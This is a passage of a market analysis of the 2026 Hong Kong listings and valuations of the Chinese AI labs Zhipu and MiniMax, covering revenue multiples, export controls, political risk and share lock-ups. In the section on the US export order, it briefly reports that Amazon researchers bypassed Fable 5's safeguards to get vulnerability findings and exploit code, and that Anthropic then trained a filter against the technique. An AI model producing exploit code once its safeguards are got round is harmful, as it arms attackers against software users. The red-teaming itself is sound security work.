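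Zhipu and MiniMax dealt with the restrictions mainly by renting computing power. MiniMax owned no training clusters, the large groups of linked chips that labs use to build models. It rented from Chinese and Singapore-based cloud companies, according to ChinaTalk. US controls mostly covered shipping chips, so a Chinese lab could generally use advanced chips in a foreign data centre without a licence. Zhipu had bought some hardware in earlier years, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. Every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese, so its access to chips abroad was less clear.

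Both labs still had some access to American chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examined vacancies at six companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax, and concluded that Chinese labs still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Chinese data centres also benefit from cheap electricity, discounted land and local subsidies, as Fortune notes, though the best domestic chips lag behind imported ones.

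Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI construction at 15% to 20% of US investment, which makes the US figure five to seven times as large. But Anthropic's revenue was more than 40 times Zhipu's, and OpenAI's was about 165 times MiniMax's. Startups probably got less than their share of Chinese computing, because cloud companies tend to supply themselves and their partners first. Even so, a national shortage of this size can't explain most of the revenue gap unless sales fall much faster than computing power does.

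It is also hard to tell a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year on computing for training. Zhang, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year just running ChatGPT for users who didn't pay. That was nearly four times the money MiniMax had before its listing, so MiniMax couldn't have matched it even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip.

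A low valuation is therefore both a result of limited computing power and a cause of it. If two companies each sell a tenth of their shares, one worth $7 billion raises $700 million and one worth $350 billion raises $35 billion. The richer company can then train better models and attract more customers, which supports its higher value. Digital Today, summarising a Financial Times article, lists easier access to capital among US labs' advantages, along with larger revenue and closer ties to established companies.

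Export controls don't make poor margins inevitable. Zhipu's API had a gross margin of 18.9% in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 models had margins of 70% to 80% on API sales, mainly because DeepSeek found cheaper ways to run them. DeepSeek faced the same chip restrictions, so at least some of Zhipu's low margin must come from its prices or efficiency.

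### Who was allowed to invest

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research supported China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers, including foreign ones, need a licence to send Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The listing doesn't forbid Americans from using Zhipu's models, paying for them or owning its shares. Amazon's cloud service added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and planned to share the revenue with Zhipu, according to Zhang.

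Zhipu's addition to the Entity List could still reduce its sales by making chips harder to obtain and foreign customers nervous. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* describes a wider reluctance in the US, where several state governments have banned DeepSeek from official networks. But government caution about Chinese software also applies to MiniMax and DeepSeek, which were not on the Entity List when Zhipu was added.

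A separate Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese AI. It bans US persons from taking certain stakes in companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance use, or that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Investors must notify the Treasury if they invest in developers of less sensitive systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, but the rule bans the investment if the developer is on the Entity List. This is why Zhipu excluded US persons from its offering, while MiniMax told them they would probably need to file a notice.

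The rule makes an exception for publicly traded securities, so it restricted American investors much less once the shares began trading. An American fund that couldn't take part in a private funding round could generally buy ordinary listed shares from another investor. Zhipu, however, warned in its December 2025 filing that its shares could not be sold or resold into the US or for the benefit of US persons. Cautious American institutions may therefore have stayed away even where the Treasury rule allowed them to buy.

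Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act wrote the investment restrictions into law and extended them to more technologies and countries. The Treasury had 450 days to write new regulations, so the act changed little for someone buying Zhipu or MiniMax shares in January. At most, investors might have paid less because they expected stricter rules later.

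Restrictions like these should lower the multiple because fewer investors can buy the shares. They could also reduce future revenue by leaving labs less to spend on training. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and the Beijing startup Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025, according to Bianews. But they raised 179 billion yuan ($26 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, counting share offerings, while the US restrictions remained in place. Chinese state funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of the year's direct investment in Chinese AI. The restrictions may have made fundraising harder, but the labs could raise money elsewhere once investors wanted to own them.

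Comparing Zhipu with MiniMax gives a rough test of the restrictions' effect on price. Zhipu, which was on the Entity List and barred American buyers from its offering, had the lower multiple both at the offer price and after the first day of trading, as we would expect if the restrictions lowered its price. Zhipu was still on the list in June, but by then it was worth more than seven times as much as MiniMax, according to 投资界's *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了*. Other influences on the two companies were therefore much stronger than any discount the restrictions caused in January.

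### Political and legal risk

Investors have for years paid less for a dollar of profit at large Chinese companies than at American ones, often by a third or more. The Chinese government can suddenly change the rules for an industry, as it did in 2021 when it barred companies that tutored students in school subjects from making a profit. The US government can blacklist a company. Technology shares, led by Alibaba's, fell after the Pentagon briefly published a blacklist, according to a Bloomberg headline. Foreign shareholders may also have trouble enforcing their rights in Chinese courts.

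Even a small yearly risk can greatly reduce the value of profits far in the future. If there is a 5% chance each year that shareholders lose everything, the chance that they still own something after ten years is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so profits expected in the tenth year are worth about 40% less than they would be without that risk. This matters a great deal for an AI lab, whose profits may be many years away. The risk should lower the multiple of revenue that investors will pay, since political risk to shareholders doesn't by itself reduce what customers spend today.

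Xu Yang of the online brokerage Tiger Brokers named cross-border regulation, high valuations and the low survival rate of AI startups among the risks that could cause Chinese AI shares to fall. This comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026), so it warrants some caution.

The same digest describes scarcity as an influence in the opposite direction. Most large Chinese models belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose shares mainly reflect shopping, games and advertising. Stock market investors who specifically wanted a Chinese AI lab could choose only between Zhipu and MiniMax. An investment manager at Fosun Asset Management said this had added to the excitement and increased the risk of mispricing.

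CITIC Securities, a large Chinese broker, valued MiniMax at 30 times expected 2026 sales, based on a comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. That valuation was well below MiniMax's actual market value. If Chinese risk had made the shares unusually cheap, a comparison with American labs should have produced a valuation above the market's.

Later comparisons between labs also showed no discount. Rhodium's estimates from August 2026 put Zhipu at about 46 times annualised revenue, OpenAI at 34 and Anthropic at 21. These revenue multiples are more relevant than the profit multiples of Alibaba or Tencent because Zhipu had no profit, though they also reflect Zhipu's faster growth.

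Even a large discount for political risk would explain little of the gap in total value. Suppose the discount reduced Zhipu's January price by 40%. Without it, Zhipu would have been worth $12.3 billion instead of $7.4 billion, or 2.5% as much as OpenAI instead of 1.5%.

### How far behind the models were

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the leading US ones by about seven months on average, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). The gap had narrowed when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a year earlier, but widened again as American labs improved. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on coding, 204 days after Opus 4.5 was released by 投资界's count, or about seven months.

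A lab that is a few months late can lose much more than a few months of sales. The first company to build a model that can reliably do some valuable job can charge a high price because customers have no alternative. By the time a follower catches up, several others may have too, and the price has fallen. If investors expect this to keep happening, they should also pay less for each dollar of the follower's revenue.

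But a seven-month delay is too short to explain the difference in sales. Anthropic has said that its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August. Seven months before January 2026, it was between those figures. Doubling Zhipu's revenue for the second half of 2025 gives about $157 million a year. If Zhipu's sales had trailed Anthropic's by only seven months, they would have been at least six times as high.

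The lag could explain more of the valuation gap if customers were willing to pay an enormous premium for the best model. Some are, particularly for difficult programming, but much office work doesn't require the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly token use in July. One AI investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic.

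That 5% could still be worth a lot. Out of 100 tasks, the five difficult ones would cost $15 at $3 each, and the other 95 would cost $19 at 20 cents each, with both prices within Rhodium's ranges. The American labs would get 44% of the money for 5% of the work, while the makers of the open models would share the rest with the cloud companies that hosted them. OpenRouter's figures probably also exaggerate Chinese models' overall popularity, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

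The technology gap and the price gap therefore reinforced each other. Chinese labs had to compete mostly for work that many models could do, in a market where prices were already low. The seven-month technology gap would have mattered less if their customers had paid American prices.

### High multiples and young companies

In January, both Chinese labs had higher multiples of 2025 revenue than OpenAI, and only Zhipu's was below Anthropic's, and only slightly. Yet thin margins, limited computing, investment restrictions, political risk and weaker models should all have made investors pay less for each dollar of the Chinese labs' revenue. The simplest reading is that these problems reduced the labs' sales but had little effect on how much investors paid per dollar of sales.

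That reading may be too simple, because young companies with very little revenue normally have high multiples. Their buyers are paying for sales that have yet to happen. A Chinese lab could have a higher multiple than OpenAI and still be cheaper than an American lab at the same stage. A simple formula shows how growth can hide a discount:

multiple today = multiple at maturity × ((1 + yearly growth) ÷ (1 + required return))^years of fast growth

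The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for taking the risk. The formula assumes steady growth and leaves out new shares sold to cover losses. Selling those shares would lower the multiple.

Suppose an American lab doubles its revenue every year for three years and then sells for 10 times revenue. If its investors require a return of 15% a year, it is worth about 53 times its current revenue. A smaller lab whose revenue grows 150% a year is worth about 103 times revenue under the same conditions. If the smaller lab is Chinese, so that investors require 20% a year and will pay only 7 times revenue at the end, its multiple falls to about 63. Being Chinese lowers its price by nearly 40%, but its multiple is still higher than the American lab's.

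A fairer comparison is with the US labs when they were about as small as Zhipu and MiniMax. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected $200 million of revenue in 2023, and a share sale in early 2023 valued it at about $29 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its 2023 revenue was around $100 million, and a funding round in early 2024 reportedly valued the company at $18.4 billion.

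| | Value | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | $29 billion | $200 million, expected for 2023 | 145 |
| Anthropic, early 2024 | $18.4 billion | about $100 million in 2023 | about 184 |
| MiniMax, January 2026 | $14 billion | $79 million in 2025 | 177 |
| Zhipu, January 2026 | $7.4 billion | $106 million in 2025 | 70 |

OpenAI's multiple looks low beside the others because it uses expected revenue. Its 2022 revenue was reportedly about $28 million, which would make the multiple roughly 1,000. That higher multiple mainly reflects the fact that ChatGPT had just appeared and investors expected sales to rise quickly.

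Anthropic is the closest match. In January 2026 it was worth about 47 times as much as Zhipu and 25 times as much as MiniMax. But when its yearly revenue was about $100 million, it was worth only 2.5 times as much as Zhipu was in January 2026, and 1.3 times as much as MiniMax was. Most of the gap therefore came from comparing companies at very different stages of growth.

The remaining discount was much larger for Zhipu, whose multiple was 62% below Anthropic's at a similar size, than for MiniMax, whose multiple was only 4% below. A general discount on Chinese companies should have affected both. Something specific to Zhipu would fit better, such as its place on the Entity List, its dependence on a few large customers, or its practice of installing models separately for each client, which is hard to expand quickly. The difference also depends on when in January it is measured. At their offer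 prices, Zhipu was 66% below Anthropic's earlier multiple and MiniMax was 54% below, but a single day of trading removed nearly all of MiniMax's gap.

Anthropic's early valuation may also be too high for a fair comparison because it came from a private funding round, where preferred shares can inflate the figure. If it was overstated by 48%, the average that Gornall and Strebulaev found for US unicorns, Anthropic was worth about $12.4 billion, or 124 times revenue. Relative to revenue, Zhipu's valuation would still have been 44% lower than Anthropic's, but MiniMax's would have been 43% higher.

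The Chinese labs were also growing more slowly than Anthropic. Anthropic's sales rose about tenfold in 2024, while Zhipu's revenue had grown 132% and MiniMax's 159% in the year before they listed. Buyers who expected those rates to continue had good reason to pay a lower multiple for the Chinese labs, wherever they were based. On that basis, MiniMax's price looks high. Zhipu's looks low only in hindsight, because few January buyers could have counted on its annualised revenue rising from $74 million that month to $1.6 billion in August, as Bianews reported.

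Some investors may have ignored revenue. *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax’s IPOs*, a January newsletter post by aiproem, describes many of them as using a rule of thumb. If OpenAI was worth about $800 billion and Anthropic $350 billion, then $5 billion to $10 billion seemed reasonable for a "second-tier" company with even a slim chance of becoming China's best lab.

If success meant becoming as valuable as Anthropic and failure meant being worth nothing, Zhipu's first closing price implied about a 2% chance of success. On this view, low sales, scarce chips and political trouble matter only as far as they change the odds. 投资界 made a related argument in June, that model companies were too young for revenue multiples to be useful and that investors were relying on coding rankings to decide which lab deserved a higher price. One successful model might raise Zhipu's chance from 2% to 4%, which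 would double its value without any change in its sales.

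## February to June 2026: Zhipu's rise to HK$1 trillion

On 12 February, Zhipu released GLM-5, its first major model since the listing. The company built it for coding and for agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Zhipu also raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. By 14 February, its shares had risen 320% since the listing, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site.

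MiniMax's shares followed a similar path until March, when they peaked at HK$1,330, eight times the offer price. By 22 June they had fallen to HK$616.50, while Zhipu's had climbed to HK$2,410. That valued Zhipu at about HK$1.07 trillion and MiniMax, which had been the more valuable of the two in January, at about HK$193 billion.

### The 2025 results

Both companies published their first annual results as listed companies in March.

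| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 724 million yuan ($106 million) | $79 million |
| Growth from 2024 | 132% | 159% |
| Analysts' average revenue forecast | 756 million yuan | $71.4 million |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| Research and development | 3.18 billion yuan ($468 million) | $253 million |
| Net loss | 4.72 billion yuan ($694 million) | $1.87 billion |
| Adjusted net loss | 3.18 billion yuan ($468 million) | $251 million |

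MiniMax's net loss was much larger than Zhipu's, but $1.59 billion of it came from revaluing preferred shares, an accounting loss that ended with the listing. Revenue more than doubled, while the adjusted loss rose only 3%, partly because MiniMax cut selling and distribution costs from $87 million to $52 million. Revenue also beat the forecast by 11%, as Zhu reported in *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

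Zhipu's revenue was 4% below the forecast, and its net loss was about a quarter larger than analysts expected. Its adjusted loss was 4.4 times revenue, compared with 3.2 times at MiniMax. Gross margin fell from 56.3% to 41.0%, which Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* attributes to the growing share of cloud sales and a lower margin on models installed at customers' sites. That margin fell from 66.0% to 48.8% because Zhipu needed more staff and other resources for the installations.

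Zhipu's shares still rose sharply on 1 April, the day after the results, opening 15% higher and reaching a record HK$938, according to AASTOCKS's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Rockets 23%+ in Early Session as 2025 Rev. Surges 1.3x*. At that peak, the shares were 35% above the previous close, and the company's value had risen by about $14 billion, more than 130 times its 2025 revenue.

The buyers were probably responding to Zhipu's growth in 2026. Its cloud business had brought in only 190 million yuan in 2025, about a quarter of total revenue. But by March the cloud business's annualised revenue was 1.7 billion yuan ($250 million), 60 times the level a year earlier. Chief executive Zhang Peng told reporters that he expected "exponential growth" in the cloud business and that Zhipu measured its commercial progress against Anthropic's, according to China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b value after AI fever override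 loss* (2026).

### Higher prices at Zhipu, a price cut at MiniMax

Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025, yet API use grew 400% in the first quarter. Olivia Xu, an analyst at JPMorgan, took this as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability. Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, told 可 and 陈 that a model developer able to raise prices while demand grows has gained some pricing power. In January, by contrast, low prices had been the main attraction of Zhipu's coding assistant. By July, its subscription abroad cost nearly as much as Claude Code, according to 36氪's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍*.

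Revenue grew less than the increases in calls and prices would suggest. Five times as many calls at 1.83 times the price would multiply revenue by about nine, but the cloud business's annualised revenue in March was only about 3.4 times January's $74 million. The periods don't match exactly, and many of the extra calls may have come from flat-fee subscribers or customers using cheaper models.

A shortage of computing power may also have helped Zhipu raise prices. Knowledge Atlas Technology told shareholders that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February, when OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, sharply increased the use of models. In a shortage, a supplier can charge more even if its product hasn't improved relative to its competitors'.

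MiniMax was less successful at raising prices. On 1 June it launched M3, a model for coding and agents, at about twice the price of its predecessor, M2.7. About a week later it permanently halved the price. 虎嗅网 contrasted this with Zhipu's price rises and argued that customers had less reason to stay with MiniMax, because a larger company could copy its enjoyable, cheap chatbots and video tools or subsidise a rival.

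MiniMax kept growing after the price cut. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 283% higher than a year earlier, and its annualised revenue rose from more than $150 million in February to more than $800 million in August. But Zhipu's first-half revenue grew 400%, and most of it now came from the cloud. Tian said investors also had trouble telling which of MiniMax's products was driving its growth, and thought this made them less willing to pay a high multiple.

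### The US order and GLM-5.2

Zhipu was already valued at more than HK$880 billion on 28 May, when its shares briefly reached HK$1,993, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). The shares then fell back, even though Zhipu announced plans on 1 June for a second listing in Shanghai and joined the Hang Seng Tech Index a week later.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

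Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and found that they could do the same, so the order denied foreign users little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

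On 13 June, hours after news of the order reached China, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. The company said advanced AI "should not belong to only a few" and that nobody should be able to withdraw it at any time. It promised to release the model's weights within days.

On Monday, 15 June, the next trading day, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% and closed about 33% higher, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump as Wall Street bets China AI fills the Anthropic gap* (2026). JPMorgan kept its "buy" rating on Zhipu and raised its target price from HK$950 to HK$1,400, but downgraded MiniMax. Bank of America began covering both companies with "buy" ratings and targets of HK$1,250 for Zhipu and HK$500 for MiniMax. Its analysts expected Chinese labs to win customers looking for good value as American models became more expensive, Quartz reported. MiniMax's shares rose 7.4% despite the JPMorgan downgrade.

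Press reports that day valued Zhipu at HK$489 billion, or about HK$1,100 a share. This figure was probably based on the price before the jump. If so, the shares had fallen about 45% from their May high, and they more than doubled in the five trading days from 15 to 22 June.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights on 17 June under a licence that allows free commercial use. The model has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses about 40 billion at a time. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, which makes it suited to long programming jobs. On Code Arena, where people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it, GLM-5.2 scored 1,595 and came second to Fable 5, so many Chinese reports called it the best model that people could use. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) notes that the ranking covered only front-end web development.

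GLM-5.2 also came close to the leading American models on other tests. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming projects, it finished about one percentage point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Fable 5, so these results didn't show that Zhipu had caught up with Anthropic's best model.

On 18 June, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, predicted that a Chinese model might match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Musk added that catching up on benchmarks was easier than matching a model's usefulness in real work. Zhipu's shares rose 26% that day to HK$2,094, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*.

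After a holiday weekend, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 42% on the morning of 22 June, to HK$2,980, before closing at HK$2,410, up 15%. The close was 72% above JPMorgan's week-old price target and 93% above Bank of America's. MiniMax gained 24% that day and finished 23% above Bank of America's target for its shares.

The US restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help write standards for future models. It also trained a filter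 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

### The value ratios on 22 June

Anthropic's post-money valuation was $965 billion and OpenAI's was $852 billion. Zhipu was worth about $137 billion and MiniMax $24.8 billion.

| | Compared with Anthropic | In January | Compared with OpenAI | In January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 14.2% | 2.1% | 16.1% | 1.5% |
| MiniMax | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

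By 18 June, Zhipu was worth more than a tenth as much as either OpenAI or Anthropic. A tenth of Anthropic's valuation corresponded to a Zhipu share price of about HK$1,690. The shares briefly passed that level on 28 May, closed just below it on 17 June, and were well above it the next day. They could cross it again in a normal week's trading.

MiniMax's value would have had to nearly quadruple to reach a tenth of Anthropic's. Its shares were 79% above their first closing price, but Anthropic's value had risen about 176% over the same months, so the gap had widened. MiniMax may have briefly passed 10% in March, since it was worth about $53 billion at its peak price and Anthropic's estimated value in January was $350 billion.

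Anthropic's $965 billion valuation dated from May, before it released Fable 5 and the government shut the model down. On 15 June, the order's effect was visible in Zhipu's value but not in Anthropic's.

### Checking the 500-times multiple

In June, 虎嗅网 published multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic, which match their valuations divided by annualised revenue of $25 billion and $44 billion respectively. Using the $47 billion that Anthropic reported in May lowers its multiple to between 20 and 21.

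The multiple of about 500 for Zhipu is its market capitalisation of roughly HK$1 trillion divided by the cloud business's annualised revenue of 1.7 billion yuan. At the closing value of HK$1.07 trillion, the multiple is about 550. But the market capitalisation covers the whole company, while the revenue excludes models installed on customers' servers. Adding the 534 million yuan that these installations brought in during 2025 reduces the multiple from about 550 to about 417.

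A bigger problem is that the cloud figure dated from March. Zhipu's half-year accounts suggest that June sales were much lower than the early July figure of $1 billion, so that figure, which gives a multiple of 137, may not be a good substitute.

The cloud business had revenue of 825 million yuan, or about $121 million, in the first six months of 2026. Its annualised figures imply revenue of about $6 million in January and $21 million in March. If February was no lower than January, and April and May were no lower than March, those five months brought in at least $75 million, leaving at most about $46 million for June. June's annualised revenue would then be at most about $560 million, giving a multiple of at least 245.

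Annualised revenue may differ from revenue in the accounts for some sales. For example, a company can count a new yearly subscription in its annualised revenue immediately, but must spread the income over the year in its accounts. But if the two measures are roughly comparable, Zhipu's sales pace nearly doubled between June and early July.

| | Annualised revenue used | Multiple on 22 June |
|---|---|---|
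| Zhipu, March cloud revenue | $250 million | about 550 |
| Zhipu, highest likely June cloud revenue | $560 million | about 245 |
| Zhipu, early July cloud revenue | $1 billion | 137 |
| MiniMax, February | $150 million | 165 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 doubled | $233 million | 106 |
| OpenAI | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May | $47 billion | 21 |

On every measure, investors paid far more per dollar of revenue for Zhipu than for Anthropic, though the published comparison probably overstated the difference by a factor of two or more.

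Almost all of Zhipu's gain on Anthropic in value came from the price investors paid per dollar of sales. Zhipu's sales grew very quickly, but so did Anthropic's. In January, Zhipu's recent sales pace was about 1.1% of Anthropic's and its price-to-sales multiple was 1.9 times as high, so its value was about 2.1% of Anthropic's. In June, Zhipu's sales were only about 1.3% of Anthropic's, even using the highest likely figure for cloud revenue plus installations, so its multiple was at least 11 times as high.

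If July revenue were used instead, Zhipu's sales would rise to 2.2% of Anthropic's, and its multiple would fall to about 6.4 times Anthropic's. The higher multiple would still account for more of the change than the growth in relative sales.

### A supplier outside US control

The multiple may have been high because investors saw Zhipu as a source of advanced AI that Washington couldn't cut off. Foreign companies that had built their software around Fable 5 lost access overnight, and the same could happen to customers of any American lab. A company that has already downloaded GLM-5.2's weights can keep running the model.

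Zhipu also depended less than many labs on American technology. Beijing Daily's *智谱市值冲破万亿港元 国产大模型站上价值重估起点* (2026) reported that Zhipu used no foreign computing power to train GLM-5.2 or serve it to customers. The model could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and several other Chinese companies on the day it was released. Zhipu had a reason to prepare for Chinese chips because restrictions had made computing power harder for it to obtain.

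虎嗅网 considered this the main reason for Zhipu's lead over MiniMax. Banks, energy companies and government bodies in China wanted data to stay on their own servers and needed a supplier that foreign governments couldn't cut off. Zhipu was still winning such work in June, including a 93.9 million yuan contract in Shenzhen, according to 智东西's *暴涨2076%，中国首个万亿AI公司诞生* (2026).

The half-year accounts weaken the part of this argument about Chinese institutions. Revenue from models installed on customers' servers fell 20.5% from a year earlier, to 129 million yuan. As 贾 noted, some of those customers were moving to the API rather than leaving Zhipu. But growth was coming from customers who used models over the internet and could switch suppliers more easily.

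Cloud sales fit the argument better. They seem to have risen rapidly around the time of the order and the GLM-5.2 release, and they reached $1.6 billion a year in August, well after Fable 5 had returned. Customers therefore had other reasons to use Zhipu, though the shutdown may have led some to try it. The order and the new model came too close together to separate their effects on sales.

The order also cannot explain most of Zhipu's rise since January, because the May high came two weeks before the order and was already 83% of the closing price on 22 June. At most, the order helped the shares recover from their fall in early June and pass the May high.

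Lifting the controls ended the shortage, but the government might still turn off Anthropic's models again. Fortune (2026) described that possibility as a threat to the company's planned listing. Zhipu was hard to block but still had difficulty making money from this, because a foreign company worried about losing access could run GLM-5.2 on its own computers without paying Zhipu.

### The case against the price

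Economist Pan Helin told 可 and 陈 that Zhipu's price certainly contained some element of a bubble. Pan thought investors were chasing a scarce AI stock with few shares available, while companies building models still had trouble making money from them. Securities Times' *智谱市值破万亿港元 国产大模型获稀缺性溢价* (2026) cited UBS analysts, who similarly attributed the high price to the lack of other listed model developers, the small free float and the lock-ups still in force.

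Zhipu traded at more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue, and Chinese commentators joked that it should be valued on a "price-to-dream ratio". JPMorgan expected Zhipu to make its first profit in 2029.

How unreasonable the price was depends on how long Zhipu could keep growing. If its market value stays the same, its multiple falls as revenue rises, and the time needed to reach a lower multiple is:

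years = ln(current multiple ÷ target multiple) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

Assuming that revenue would double every year, 虎嗅网 estimated that Zhipu would need about five years to reach a multiple of 30, close to OpenAI's, and six to reach 20, close to Anthropic's. These estimates are somewhat too high. Starting from a multiple of 500, annual doubling gives 4.1 and 4.6 years.

The calculation below uses the June closing price and Anthropic's multiple of 20.5. It includes growth rates of 100% (doubling), 132% (Zhipu's rate for 2025) and 400% (Zhipu's rate for the first half of 2026).

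| Starting multiple for Zhipu | 100% growth a year | 132% | 400% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 (March revenue) | 4.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 245 (highest likely June revenue) | 3.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 137 (early July revenue) | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

Few companies double their sales four or five years in a row, and doing so gets harder as they grow. But Zhipu would need two fewer years of doubling starting from the July figure than from the March one. Much of the argument over its price therefore depended on sales that investors couldn't yet see.

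The calculation is generous to Zhipu in two ways. First, it keeps the share price flat, so buyers would earn nothing while they waited. If they wanted a return of 15% a year, the 4.7 years would become 5.9. Second, it treats a dollar of Zhipu's sales as worth as much as a dollar of Anthropic's, although Zhipu's estimated gross margin was only about 40% of Anthropic's. A fairer target might be a multiple of about eight. To reach that from 550, Zhipu's sales would have to double every year for six years, or for 7.6 years if investors also required the 15% return.

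Forecasts didn't support the price either. The broker China Merchants Securities expected Zhipu's revenue to be 3.54 billion yuan in 2026, 8.11 billion in 2027 and 15.02 billion in 2028. Zhipu's June value was 62 times even the 2028 forecast, three times Anthropic's multiple at the time.

Those forecasts soon looked far too low. 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) put August's annualised revenue at about 10.8 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), well above the forecast for all of 2027. An investor had told 36氪 that Zhipu might reach $1 billion to $1.5 billion by the end of the year, and it passed $1.5 billion four months early. Zhipu took five months to grow from $100 million to $1 billion, compared with 15 for Anthropic.

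To justify its 22 June value at Anthropic's multiple, Zhipu needed about $6.7 billion of annual revenue. Its annualized revenue in August was nearly a quarter of that, so sales would still have to roughly quadruple. The new revenue was also less profitable than the old. Zhipu's overall gross margin fell from 50.0% in the first half of 2025 to 26.4% a year later, even though the company had roughly doubled its average API price since the start of 2026.

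## July 2026: what happened when early investors could sell

In June, UBS analysts named Zhipu's small free float and its lock-ups among the reasons for its high share price. Zhipu's cornerstone investors became free to sell on 8 July, six months after the listing, and MiniMax's first lock-ups ended a day later. If a shortage of shares had been holding up the two prices, a larger supply should have brought them down.

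### How a small float can raise a price

An investor who thinks a company's shares are cheap can buy them, but one who thinks they are expensive and owns none can usually only stay away. Edward Miller therefore concluded in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that the most optimistic investors set the price, and that it falls as more shares become available.

Suppose investors' estimates of a share's value run evenly from HK$50 to HK$150, and that together they have enough money to hold 100 million shares. If only 5 million shares trade, the most optimistic 5% of investors can hold them all. The price will be HK$145, the lowest estimate within that group. If 50 million shares trade, the price will be HK$100. The general formula is:

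price = average estimate + half the range of estimates × (1 − 2 × tradable shares ÷ shares investors could hold)

The share price depends as much on how widely investors' estimates differ as on how many shares can be traded. If the estimates ranged only from HK$90 to HK$110, the price with 5 million tradable shares would be HK$109.

Pessimists can push the price down by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If they sold 20 million borrowed shares in the first example, the price would drop from HK$145 to HK$125. But short sellers in Hong Kong must arrange to borrow shares before selling them, and investors under a lock-up generally can't lend theirs. Before July, shorting 1% of Zhipu's shares would have required borrowing about a quarter of those that could be traded.

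*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), by Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, added the possibility of resale. In their model, investors may pay more than they think a share is worth because they hope to sell it later to someone more optimistic. This makes the price higher and more volatile, especially when few shares trade. The price drops when a lock-up ends, even though everyone knew the date, because optimistic outsiders had assumed that insiders shared their opinion and would keep their shares, and are surprised when insiders sell.

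Index funds can add to the shortage because they have to buy the shares in their index whatever the price. But the main Hong Kong indexes weight companies by their tradable shares, so a small float also reduces the amount that funds must buy.

### Evidence from the dot-com years

American internet companies had similar floats in the late 1990s. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong noted that many had recently listed with about 80% of their shares locked up. Internet shares gained more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of it by the end of that year. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), linked the crash to an unprecedented number of expiring lock-ups and to selling by insiders. By one of their measures, internet shares underperformed by an average of 33% in the long run after their lock-ups ended.

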